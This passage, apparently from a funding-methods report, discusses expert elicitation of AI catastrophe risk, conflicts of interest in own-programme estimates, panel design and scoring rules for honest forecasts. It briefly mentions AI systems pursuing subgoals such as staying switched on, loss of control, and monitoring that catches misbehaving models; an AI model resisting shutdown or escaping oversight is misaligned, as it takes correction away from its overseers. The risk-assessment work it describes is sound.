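In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical work.

Deliberately slowing AI down could reduce the risk this century by either more or less than 80%, because the forecasts are conditional on slow progress and don't estimate the effect of imposing it. Forecasters did say that rapid progress is more dangerous partly because it leaves society less time to adapt. But progress might be slow because the research turned out to be hard, in which case no company would be trying to get around a treaty or working in secret. An imposed slowdown might also fail to keep AI at the level of an assistant until 2030. On the other hand, it could come with far more safety research than a natural slowdown.

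These forecasts also allow for precautions that people take along the way. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some panel members expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a tenth of humanity could die. If additional preparation means acting before these smaller disasters, its benefit may be lower than it would be if governments never reacted.

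The same survey provides a rough check on the MIT-led panel's estimates. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurred, would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. The MIT-led panel gave a higher chance of catastrophe, 21.5% by 2030, even though it
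 counted only dangerous capabilities and set the threshold at a million deaths or $100 billion.

If the financial threshold is the same, an event that needs only 50 deaths should be more likely than one that needs a million. The product of two medians is only approximate, and the MIT-led panel's mean is more sensitive than a median to a few very worried experts. Its members could also count collapses of democracy or privacy, and perhaps losses that accumulated over several years. Whatever the reason, the difference is large enough that a funder should check that two panels considered the same event before combining a baseline risk from one with a relative reduction from the other.

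### Estimating the parts of an attack

Murray and colleagues, who work at SaferAI, use the IDEA protocol differently. Instead of asking experts for the total risk, they divide it into parts that experts can judge separately. In their model of cyberattacks, the expected damage in a year is

$$\text{damage} = N \times a \times s \times D$$

where $N$ is the number of attackers, $a$ the number of attempts each makes in a year, $s$ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and $D$ the damage from a success. To estimate $s$, they list the steps of an attack and the chance of completing each. Experts give a most likely value and a range for every part, and the analyst runs a simulation to obtain a range for the total.

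In an invented example, a hundred groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $10 million of damage, so the expected damage is $100 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected damage rises to $400 million. A safeguard that brings the success rate back to 2% but doesn't change the number of attempts reduces it to $200 million.

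The safeguard has halved the damage, but the damage is still above the $100 million expected with little or no use of AI, which Murray and colleagues call the "baseline".

Murray and colleagues also ask experts how each part of the risk model would change with an AI model's score on relevant tests, so that the analyst can update the estimate for a new AI model without reconvening the panel. Judging by the laboratory trial, the link between test scores and real harm may be the weakest part of such a risk model.

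Murray and colleagues intend their method to also cover biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI, but they have tested it extensively only on cyberattacks. Loss of control looks much harder to model, because experts can't use past cases to estimate the number of attempts and the success rate, as they can for cyberattacks. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all such models are hard to check because data on harm from AI is scarce, and they do not claim that theirs suits gradual risks such as disruption of the labour market.

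### Language models on the panel

Few people are experts in both AI and a field such as biological weapons, so Murray and colleagues explore using language models to make some of the estimates, after comparing the models' answers with those of human experts. *Scalable Delphi* considers replacing human panels with language models.

Using a model to answer questions about preparation is attractive because the questions multiply quickly. Five programmes, four budget sizes and three levels of alignment difficulty make 60 combinations. A model could answer all of them and then repeat the exercise with different wording, whereas human experts would tire long before the end.

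A model's agreement with human experts is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model may have read the panel's published results during training. If it puts the risk from weapons and cyberattacks at 12% with pragmatic mitigations, it could be repeating the figure from the MIT-led study. A fairer comparison would use human answers that were unpublished when the model was trained, along with seed questions settled after that date, including some conditional ones. Several copies of one model are also not independent experts, even if the analyst gives each a different role.

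Language models can influence a panel without making any estimates. In the MIT-led study, experts saw AI-generated summaries of one another's comments, with the full comments underneath. According to the summary for misalignment, scepticism about pragmatic mitigations "dominates", yet the panel's average estimate implied that mitigations would remove nearly half of the risk. The summary was based on 12 comments, though 125 experts said they had expertise in this risk. At least one expert read it closely enough to quote another line and argue with it. Coordinators who use such summaries should check them against the numerical answers before the next round.

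### The figures side by side

The table gives means for the MIT-led panel and medians for the rest. The last two rows compare different rates of AI progress, not different levels of preparation.

| Study | Panel | Event | Horizon | Preparation assumed | Risk before | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | 68 to 125 experts per risk | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, from one of the five risks tabulated above | 2025 to 2030 | Unspecified "pragmatic mitigations" | 16.6% to 21.5% | 7% to 12% |
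| Forecasting Research Institute, biological risk | 46 experts | Human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, if AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 2028 | Protection against jailbreaks and screening of genetic orders | 1.25% | 0.4% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, major risks | Regular panel of AI experts | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2030 | None: slow instead of rapid progress | 1% | 0.08% |
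| Forecasting Research Institute, major risks | Regular panel of AI experts | AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity | By 2100 | None: slow instead of rapid progress | 10% | 2% |

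## When experts judge their own programmes

The people who know most about an AI safety programme usually run it, work on it or depend on its grants. Their estimates of how much risk it would remove are own-programme estimates, like those ALLFED's members gave for resilient foods. Readers may suspect that a high estimate reflects *motivational bias*, the distortion of a judgement by what the expert stands to gain or wishes to be true. But staff can also rate their own programme highly for other reasons, at least one of which is good.

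### Four reasons for a high estimate

Suppose that staff expect a programme to remove 20% of the risk of AI catastrophe, while outside experts expect it to remove 8%.

The staff may be exaggerating because they want funding or a better reputation. Trial researchers interviewed for *Practices and Attitudes of Swiss Stakeholders Regarding Investigator-Initiated Clinical Trial Funding Acquisition* reported that many doctors who lead trials deliberately understate their budgets to improve their chances of getting a grant. One sponsor no longer lets them draw up their own budgets. Self-interest can also bias honest staff, since someone who has spent ten years on a line of research will find it painful to conclude that it doesn't help. Concern for reputation can also lower an estimate. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz in *Is solar power getting cheaper* that experts risk being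 "laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in a technology's cost within ten years, although the cost of solar power has fallen that fast.

The gap may instead come from selection, because people join work they already believe in. Suppose three programmes would each remove 10% of the risk. Self-interest doesn't affect how researchers judge them, but each judgement contains a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and everyone joins the programme they rate highest. The largest of three such errors averages about 0.85 standard deviations, or 4.2 points, so researchers will rate their own programme at about 14% on average and the other two at about 8%.

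Staff may also know more. They have seen unpublished results, and they know which colleagues are good and which approaches have already failed. This is a reason to trust their estimate, but inside experience can also mislead. A researcher interviewed for *Projection of participant recruitment to primary care research* described a family doctor who is interested in back pain and sees three patients with it a week. The doctor assumes that each colleague in the practice also sees three, but they each see perhaps one, because patients with back pain have been going to the doctor with that interest.

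Finally, staff and outsiders may picture the same programme differently. The staff may assume that they will have access to AI companies' best models and that their grant will be renewed after two years, while an outsider who has read a two-page summary may assume neither.

### Telling the reasons apart

A funder can separate these reasons to some extent by changing one thing at a time. One useful comparison group is people who applied to join the programme and didn't get in. They believed in the work enough to apply, but no longer have a job that depends on it. Here is how the answers might develop:

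| Estimates of the relative reduction | Staff | Outside experts | Rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 20% | 8% | not asked |
| After everyone reads the same detailed description | 17% | 8% | not asked |
| After everyone also reads the unpublished results | 17% | 11% | 15% |

The detailed description closes 3 points of the original 12-point gap, so the staff had been picturing a larger programme. The unpublished results close another 3, which reflects inside knowledge. Rejected applicants who have read the same material still give estimates 4 points higher than the outside experts do, probably because of selection. Staff interest could account for the last 2 points, but so could knowledge that is hard to write down, such as a sense of which colleagues do careful work.

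This division is rough, because rejected applicants may be less able than the staff, or resentful. A funder can check the result by asking the staff about a nearly identical programme at another organisation. If they give their own programme 17% and the other one 9%, a general belief in that kind of research can't explain the difference. The funder could also ask people again after they have left the programme, or compare staff whose contracts depend on the next grant with colleagues in permanent posts.

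Inside knowledge is the easiest of the four reasons to test directly, because staff who have it should predict the programme's next results better than outsiders do. If they don't, the funder has less reason to defer to them about the programme's effect on the risk of catastrophe.

### Doctors who forecast their own trials

A large study in medicine tested experts' estimates about their own programmes. For *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked the leaders of newly registered trials how likely they were to find a statistically significant benefit, recruit the planned number of patients and finish on time. Of the 4,443 leaders they invited, 740 replied.

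| Event | Trials with a known outcome | Mean forecast | How often it happened | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 104 | 59.6% | 43.3% | 0.76 |
| Full recruitment | 281 | 78.8% | 42.7% | 0.64 |
| Finishing on time | 536 | 72.2% | 13.4% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the probability that the leader of a random trial in which the event happened had made a higher forecast than the leader of a random trial in which it didn't. This would be 0.5 if the leaders were guessing.

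The leaders were too optimistic on all three questions. Someone who always answered 50% would have had the same Brier score on the first question and much better scores on the other two. But the leaders had some idea of whether their treatments would work. A funder who ignored their forecasts would lose that information, but one who lowered them all and preserved their order could keep much of it. The leaders had almost no idea of whether their own trial would finish late, though one might expect them to know that best. An AI safety team could also be right about which of its ideas are promising and still badly underestimate how long they will take, which matters a great deal if dangerous AI may arrive within a few years.

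Benjamin and colleagues can't say how much of the optimism came from self-interest. They suggest that some leaders wanted to project confidence, and that others may have put little effort into an unpaid survey, since nearly all the answers were multiples of five. They also mention an earlier study of neurology trials in which researchers who helped run the trials were no more optimistic about the treatments than independent experts. Optimism seems to have been common throughout that field, so replacing the trial researchers with independent experts would not have removed it.

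Drug companies have a stronger reason to want honest answers. GlaxoSmithKline routinely uses SHELF when it decides whether to continue developing a drug, as its statisticians describe in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*. Experts, who can include members of the drug's own team, agree on a probability distribution for how well it works. The statisticians then calculate the chance that the next trial will succeed. Suppose the experts see a 60% chance that the drug works as hoped and a 40% chance that it does nothing. If the trial has a 90% chance of detecting the hoped-for effect and a 2.5% chance of a false positive, the chance of success is

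$$0.6 \times 90\% + 0.4 \times 2.5\% = 55\%$$

This calculation makes it harder for the team to confuse a well-designed trial with a drug that works. About a fifth of the leaders in the study by Benjamin and colleagues gave their trial at least a 90% chance of showing a significant benefit. Trials often have an 80% chance of detecting the effect they are designed to detect, so even someone certain that the treatment worked as hoped should usually have given less than 90%.

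The team may want its project to survive, but the company pays for a failed trial and will see its result. A foundation that funds AI safety also pays for failures but may never find out which of its programmes failed.

### What energy experts expected from bigger budgets

Energy researchers have asked how much a larger research budget would improve a technology, which is closer to the question about AI safety. *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations* (Anadón, Nemet and Verdolini, 2013) combined three studies in which 67 experts estimated what nuclear reactors would cost to build in 2030. In two of the studies, the experts made estimates for current government research spending, a budget they recommended, half that budget and ten times that budget.

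The recommended budgets ranged from 1.5 to 20 times current spending, so none of the experts who named a budget wanted a cut. This could be because they were all lobbying for their field, because people who believe in nuclear research become nuclear researchers, or because governments really were spending too little.

The cost estimates are harder to explain by self-interest, which would presumably lead people in the industry to promise cheap reactors. Industry experts expected reactors to cost about 32% more than academics did, and experts from public institutions expected them to cost about 14% more. Anadón and colleagues suggest that industry experts think more about labour, materials, licences and permits, which academics rarely have to deal with. American experts gave estimates about 22% lower than Europeans did, perhaps because Europe had more recent experience of building reactors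 and going over budget.

These figures describe differences in the expected cost, which corresponds to the baseline risk in an AI study. The effect of research corresponds to the relative risk reduction. In their main model, Anadón and colleagues assume that this effect is the same percentage for every group:

$$\ln(\text{cost}) = \text{constant} - 0.084 \ln(\text{research budget}) + \text{other terms}$$

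The model therefore can't show whether industry experts had more faith in research than academics did. The researchers also tried versions that let effects vary between groups, and report results in line with the main ones. They say that doubling the research budget lowers the expected cost by 8%, but their equation implies about 6%, because doubling the budget multiplies the cost by $2^{-0.084} \approx 0.94$.

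The differences between groups also vary by technology. For solar power, *The Effects of Expert Selection, Elicitation Design, and R&D Assumptions* (Verdolini, Diaz Anadon and colleagues, 2015) found that an expert's type of employer made no difference to the central cost estimate. The published version of *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts' confidence* (Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini, 2016) covers 169 experts and five energy technologies. Academics gave more optimistic best-case estimates than industry experts for nuclear power and carbon capture, but more pessimistic ones for biofuels. An analyst who corrected every industry estimate in the same direction would therefore make some of them worse.

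Energy experts as a whole turned out to be too pessimistic. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) checked old forecasts for six technologies against actual costs in 2019. Simple formulas that extrapolate from time or from the amount of equipment installed did better than experts, and the formulas' ranges contained the true cost much more often. Both underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. In *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the Italian climate research centre CMCC quotes the researchers' caution that they studied one period and a set of technologies whose costs tend to move together.

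This is good evidence that experts in a field don't always exaggerate what it will achieve. It is weaker evidence about experts' estimates for their own programmes, because Meng and colleagues compared forecasting methods, not experts with and without a stake. They also didn't test the experts' estimates of what a bigger research budget would do. Costs fell for many reasons, including government policies and growing markets, and nobody observed what they would have been with a different budget.

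### Who answers surveys about AI

Researchers who survey AI experts have to decide whom to ask, and the people they ask decide whether to answer. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine-learning papers, and estimates that about 10% responded. Altogether, 111 people took part. They rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

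| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

The first row shows how much a survey's result can depend on its sample. A panel of academics would average 3.3, while an equal mix of academics and safety researchers would average 2.4. But the groups hardly differ on whether safety work wastes time, and industry respondents disagreed with that statement even more than the safety researchers did. People who disagree about the baseline risk may therefore agree more closely about the value of safety work.

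The averages for safety researchers probably come from only seven people, since each is a multiple of one seventh. Most of the safety researchers in the sample had taken part in the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Field acknowledges that people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to reply.

Field also found that the people who knew least about AI safety were the least concerned. For example, he asked about *instrumental convergence*, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. People who knew the term better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks were overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

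The correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. The safety researchers in the sample could produce part of the correlation by themselves, because they are both familiar with the term and worried. Field asked participants to read a short passage about AI, which for most of them was an argument about its dangers. Their opinions changed too little for him to show an effect, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test.

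Safety researchers can use this finding to dismiss sceptics as uninformed, but sceptics could say the same of the most concerned participants, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. These gaps in knowledge are a better reason to give all participants the same evidence than to exclude any of them.

A 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, had a similar selection problem. It found broad agreement among experts about what companies developing artificial general intelligence should do, such as assessing risks before releasing a model. An anonymous reviewer for The Unjournal warned in *Evaluation 1 of "Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance"* (2025) that safety-minded people may have been over-represented. david_reinstein and Pacchiardi (2025), in *Unjournal evaluation of "Towards best practices in AGI safety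 and governance"*, quote the reviewers' further criticisms that more than 40% of respondents worked for or were affiliated with such companies, and that some of the statements came from the companies' own practices, so the agreement partly reflected companies endorsing what they already did.

One reviewer also pointed out that the questions barely required respondents to consider trade-offs. Respondents might support outside audits in general but not an audit that delayed a product by six months. Questions for a panel on additional preparation should therefore state the price and the delay, especially if some panel members would bear them.

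### Everyone has something at stake

Staff at AI companies may own shares that would lose value in a slowdown, so they have a reason to underestimate the baseline risk. They also have a reason to overrate any safeguard that would let their company release its next model.

Safety researchers owe their jobs to the belief that the risk is high and that research can lower it. Someone who overstates both the baseline risk and the relative reduction by 50% will overstate the absolute reduction by a factor of 2.25.

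Sceptics have often defended their position in public for years, so changing their minds would be embarrassing. Some work in fields that could lose money or access to computing power if governments took AI risk more seriously. Grant recipients may hesitate to tell a funder that its money achieves little, especially when the same funder runs the panel.

An analyst who discounts only one of these groups has in effect decided in advance who is right about AI. It is fairer to ask every expert whether their income, job or reputation would suffer if the panel found that the programme removed no risk, and whether any of these would suffer if the panel found that it removed half. A safety researcher might answer yes to the first question, and a prominent sceptic yes to the second.

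### Remedies and their weaknesses

The easiest remedy is disclosure, but readers who learn of a conflict of interest don't know how far to adjust the estimate. Disclosure can also make matters worse. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, asked people to guess the value of coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid more when the guess was high suggested higher values, and they exaggerated further when they had to disclose this incentive. The guessers didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. A panel can make disclosure more useful by publishing the average estimate with and without the experts who have a stake.

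Another option is to let experts rate only other people's programmes. If they compete for the same money, though, they have a reason to mark one another down, or to trade favourable ratings. Even honest experts can produce an unfair result. Suppose three teams rate one another's programmes:

| | Programme A | Programme B | Programme C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A's rating | excluded | 12% | 12% |
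| Team B's rating | 4% | excluded | 4% |
| Team C's rating | 4% | 4% | excluded |
| Average | 4% | 8% | 8% |

Every team gives the same rating to both of the programmes it judges, so nobody thinks A is worse than the others. A's average is half that of the others only because A's team gives higher ratings than the other teams and can't rate its own programme.

Excluding own-programme estimates can also make all the averages too low. In the earlier example of selection, three programmes each removed 10% of the risk, and researchers joined the one they happened to overrate. If a panel has equal numbers from each programme and everybody rates all three, the errors cancel and each programme's average is 10%. Without the own-programme ratings, each average falls to 8%. The exclusion is justified only if self-interest adds more error than the exclusion does.

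A funder can also appoint an outside panel to question programme staff. The US National Research Council used such panels to review the Department of Energy's applied research. Panel members heard from programme managers, then estimated the chances of success with and without the department's support. Anadón and colleagues recount that in 2007 the council strongly recommended that the department use expert elicitation when allocating its research budget. An outside panel can use insiders' knowledge but makes the final judgement itself. However, the staff choose much of what the panel sees, and outsiders may not know which awkward questions to ask. AI companies can also refuse to show the panel confidential results. Outsiders are hard to find because most people who understand AI safety have worked for a company, received a grant or taken a public position.

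Earthquake specialists separate these roles more formally. American nuclear regulators, the Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) after two large studies had produced very different estimates of earthquake risk at nuclear plants. Under its procedure, *proponents* argue for a particular model, while *resource experts* supply data without arguing for a conclusion. *Evaluators* question both and assign weights to the models. They must represent the whole range of views that informed specialists could defend, not only their own. A separate panel checks whether they followed the procedure and considered all the evidence.

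Proponents don't have to pretend to be neutral, which suits AI safety because few people in the field are neutral. However, evaluators come from the same small community and may have been proponents themselves a year earlier. A full study can take several years, by which time the AI systems it considered may be obsolete. AI evaluators would also have much less data for weighing theories of catastrophe than earthquake specialists, who can check parts of their models against recorded tremors.

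Pairing opponents helps to find out what they actually disagree about, but it may not change their estimates, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it brought sceptics and concerned experts together for eight weeks. Similarly, 17 of the nuclear experts met to discuss their estimates after giving individual answers, but only a few changed them even slightly (Anadón, Bosetti and colleagues, 2012, *Expert Judgments about RD&D and the Future of Nuclear Energy*). Two opponents can also share a mistake, such as assuming that AI companies will use whatever safety researchers discover.

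Analysts can avoid asking insiders to judge their own programmes. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues used to forecast the costs of energy technologies. They asked experts how complex each component was and how much it had to be customised for each site, then used past data on similar technologies to convert the answers into forecasts. When they tested the method on solar and wind power, 83% to 100% of the forecast ranges overlapped with actual costs. AI safety staff could similarly say how many researchers they can train in a year or how often their monitoring system catches a misbehaving model. But no past data exist for converting those answers into a reduction in the risk of catastrophe, so someone would still have to estimate that reduction by judgement.

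### A panel for three competing programmes

Suppose a foundation has $50 million for one of three programmes: alignment research, independent testing of AI models before release, or monitoring of AI agents inside companies. It could combine several of these remedies by dividing the work as follows:

| Role | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Eight evaluators | Two safety researchers, two company employees, two sceptics and two safety regulators from other industries | Estimate what all three programmes would achieve |
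| Two proponents per programme | Programme staff | Supply evidence, answer questions and give their own estimates separately |
| One critic per programme | Someone who doubts it and doesn't work for a rival | Look for gaps in the evidence |
| One adviser | A specialist in AI safety | Help word the questions without answering them |
| Analyst and facilitator | People with no stake in the decision | Run the study and combine the answers |

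Eight evaluators is a normal panel size, but Hanea and colleagues recommend recruiting a few more in case some drop out. They also recommend including a specialist who doesn't answer the questions. No evaluator should work for or receive money from any of the three programmes, so that everyone can rate all three. The foundation should publish the evaluators' other interests and let someone else choose the analyst, since it may favour one of the programmes.

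The proponents first describe their programmes on the same form, which covers budget, staff, starting date and access to companies' models. Each evaluator then gives one baseline risk, which applies to all three programmes, and a relative reduction for each. They do this privately before hearing from the proponents and critics, and again afterwards. Two intermediate steps per programme bring the total to ten quantities, or 20 if the evaluators estimate each one twice. Hanea and colleagues cite advice that 20 questions are reasonable for one day.

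The second round should be held in person if the foundation can afford it. Nemet and colleagues found that experts gave ranges about 33% wider in person than by post or online, so they were probably less overconfident. The researchers could not rule out that experts who agreed to an interview were less certain to begin with.

The results might look like this:

| Mean relative reduction | Alignment research | Independent testing | Monitoring |
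|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's own staff | 20% | 14% | 12% |
| Evaluators before the hearing | 8% | 9% | 3% |
| Evaluators after the hearing | 11% | 9% | 4% |
| After the hearing, without the safety researchers | 8% | 9% | 4% |
| After the hearing, without the sceptics | 13% | 10% | 5% |

Monitoring comes last in every row, so the foundation can drop it without deciding which evaluators to trust. Its choice between the other programmes depends on whether it trusts the two safety researchers, who on average thought that alignment research would remove 20% of the risk. The analyst should ask what these researchers learned at the hearing, and whether the other six evaluators saw the same evidence and found it unconvincing. The foundation also needs each evaluator's estimate of the absolute reduction in risk, because those who think AI is most dangerous may prefer a different programme from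 the rest.

If the foundation still can't decide between the programmes based on the answers, it could pay for the first year of both and see which programme comes closer to meeting its own goals. The evaluators should set those goals, because staff would have a reason to choose easy ones if their funding depended on meeting them.

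## Rewarding truthful estimates when no outcome can be observed

A funder can also try to make honesty pay. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula for rewarding forecasters under which they expect to do best by reporting the probability they actually believe. Under the Brier score, for example, someone who believes the probability is $p$ but reports $r$ expects a squared-error penalty of

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

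which is smallest when $r = p$.

Paying experts according to how well their estimates match outcomes fails for AI catastrophe because the outcome comes too late to pay anyone, and nobody will ever observe how much risk a programme removed. The estimates can also influence funding, which gives experts a financial motive to bias them.

### When a higher estimate brings in funding

Suppose an expert believes that a programme has a 5% chance of meeting its goal. The funder deducts $10,000 times the squared error from the expert's fee. But funding follows the estimate, so the expert also gains $2,000 times the probability reported. The expected gain is

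$$2{,}000\,r - 10{,}000\left[(r-p)^2 + p(1-p)\right]$$

and it is highest when

$$r = p + \frac{2{,}000}{20{,}000} = 5\% + 10\% = 15\%$$

An honest report would cost the expert $375 on average, while a report of 15% costs $275. Tripling the estimate is therefore worth $100.

A larger penalty reduces the exaggeration, but the penalty needed soon becomes absurdly large. Keeping the exaggeration to one percentage point would take a penalty of $100,000 times the squared error. If the expert gained $100,000 times the reported probability, as someone whose salary depends on the grant might, it would take a penalty of $5 million times the squared error.

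*Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) designs scoring rules for experts who care which decision follows from their forecast. In this example, the funder could also charge the expert $2,000 multiplied by the reported probability, which would cancel the gain and make 5% the best report again. But this works only if the funder knows how much the expert stands to gain. If the expert really gains $3,000 multiplied by the reported probability, the expert's best report is still 5 points too high.

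The problem is worse when funding depends on a threshold. If the funder supports any programme with at least a 12% chance of success, an expert who believes the chance is 5% but reports 12% adds only $49 to their expected penalty (10,000 × 0.07²). Anyone who values the grant at more than $49 will report 12%.

### Forecasts that choose between programmes

Even an expert with no outside stake may have a reason to lie if the forecast determines which programme goes ahead. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) explains that an ordinary proper scoring rule stops working here because the decision-maker sees the outcome of only the chosen option.

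Suppose programme A has a 50% chance of success and programme B has 10%. The funder will choose whichever programme the expert rates higher and deduct $10,000 times the squared error of that programme's estimate from the expert's pay. If the expert is honest, the funder chooses A and the average deduction is $2,500. If the expert instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the funder chooses B, and the false estimate for A is never tested. The average deduction is then $900, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

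Othman and Sandholm studied this problem in 2010 for *decision markets*, where forecasts of each option's results determine which option the decision-maker takes. As *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) recounts, they showed that if the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all options alike can reliably lead them to the one that is best. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) considers the related problem of scoring decision-makers when the score can depend only on the outcome of the option they chose.

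Chen and colleagues avoided the problem by making the decision partly random. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) gives the two conditions: every option must have some chance of being chosen, and the funder must divide the ordinary score by the probability of the choice that was made. An unlikely choice then counts for more, which exactly offsets its rarity. In the example, an expert who reports honestly loses $2,500 + $900 = $3,400 on average, however likely each programme is to go ahead. An expert who reports 5% for A loses $5,425 on average.

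Individual penalties can be far larger than these averages. If the funder gives A only a 1% chance of going ahead after the false report, and A does go ahead and succeeds, the expert owes $902,500. Experts who dislike risk might refuse to take part or distort their answers. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) has forecasters trade contracts instead of receiving scores. The average payoff is the same, but the spread of payoffs may differ.

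Competition between experts can replace the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* proves that with two or more experts, the funder can choose the best option every time if one expert's gain is another's loss and the funder judges each option by its most favourable forecast. If one expert lies and reports 5% for A, a rival can report 50%, get A chosen and beat the liar by $2,025 on average. The weakness is that when experts honestly disagree about a safety programme, the funder must follow the most optimistic forecast.

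### Giving the expert a share

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an option and predicts how well it will turn out. They prove that the only scoring rules that never reward a bad recommendation are equivalent to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision-maker's payoff.

An expert could buy shares that each pay $100 if the chosen programme succeeds. The first share costs $1, the second $2, and so on. An expert who recommends A, with its 50% chance of success, will buy shares until the price reaches $50, so the number bought reveals the expert's estimate. The expected profit is $1,225, compared with $45 for recommending B, so the expert now wants the funder to choose the better programme.

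The funder can't also pay for accurate predictions of other things, such as how uncertain the result is. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that this would tempt the expert to recommend whichever project is easiest to predict. They also rule out *short-selling*, in which an expert profits if the project does badly, because it would give the expert a reason to recommend a bad project.

A share also has to outweigh the expert's other interests. If B's staff would pay the expert $2,000 to recommend B, the extra $1,180 from recommending A isn't enough. With ten times as many shares at each price, the extra would be $11,800, which is enough.

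An AI safety funder could meet some of these conditions:

| Method | What it requires | Where a funder could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling the stake | Knowing what each expert gains from a higher estimate | Grants and fees, but hardly reputation or belief in the work |
| Random decisions | Giving every programme a chance and observing the result | Small grants with goals due within a year or two |
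| Competing experts | Well-informed rivals who don't collude | Near-term goals that outsiders also understand |
| Shares | Measuring what the chosen programme was worth | Programmes with a measurable product, such as a monitoring system |

Random decisions look the most practical of these methods for a foundation that makes many small grants. It could give the better-looking proposals an 80% chance of funding and the others a 20% chance, so that no score is multiplied by more than five. But staff would still have an outside stake, because they would want their own proposals in the 80% group. Every method in the table also needs an observable outcome, so a funder can use them to pay for honest forecasts of whether a monitoring system will work, but not of how much risk it will remove.

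### Paying forecasters to predict one another

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two groups that can't communicate and paying each forecaster for coming close to the other group's median, which substitutes for the missing outcome. The funder can settle the payments as soon as everyone has answered, even if the question is about 2100.

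Forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other may agree on an answer that takes no work. In the paper's example, three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, no one gains by being the only one to change their answer. But if everyone knows that one of the three will always do the serious modelling, and expects careful people to reach the same answer, the others have to do it too if they want to win.

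The paper also models forecasters who care about the truth as well as the prize. If $\alpha$ is the weight they put on the truth and $\pi$ the weight on matching the others, their best report is

$$f = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\text{truth}] + \frac{\pi}{\alpha+\pi}\,E[\text{others' average}]$$

where $E$ means what the forecaster expects. Forecasters who think the others are unbiased will expect the same value for both, so they report what they believe. Someone who believes a programme removes 5% of the risk but expects the others to say 12% will report about 10% if the prize matters three times as much as the truth.

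The model assumes that forecasters start with no shared information, which is unrealistic for AI. Suppose a well-known survey suggests a reduction of 10%, a forecaster's own research suggests 2%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest estimate is 6%. With the same weights as before, the best report is higher, at 8.4%, because the other forecasters have seen the survey but not this forecaster's research.

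### A test on questions with answers

Karger and colleagues used questions they could check to test whether reciprocal scoring makes forecasts less accurate. In early June 2021, they asked people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases in New York, the oil price and the number of earthquakes. They randomly assigned participants to three groups and analysed 1,284 of them. The first group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, and the second competed for the same prizes by matching the forecasts of a panel of 17 superforecasters. The third entered a $100 lottery in which their answers did not affect their chance of winning.

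| Condition | Participants | Error of the median forecast | Error across all five quantiles | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 minutes |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 minutes |
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 minutes |

The errors are group medians on a standardised scale. On the main measure, reciprocal scoring did about as well as paying for accuracy, and both did better than the lottery. On the second measure, which covers the whole range each person gave, paying for accuracy did significantly better, which matters to a funder who wants to know how uncertain the experts are.

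The experiment was also easier than the intended use, because the superforecasters on the panel were competing for accuracy prizes. The people trying to match them therefore had a target tied to real outcomes. On a question about AI catastrophe, where no outcome can be observed, both groups would only be predicting each other.

### What pandemic policies would change

The second experiment did use two such groups. In the summer of 2020, the researchers recruited two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records and asked them how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year and the next. The forecasters then estimated how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies and each of two bundles of policies. They worked alone for four days before joining their team's discussions. The exercise took two weeks, and the final sample was 22 people.

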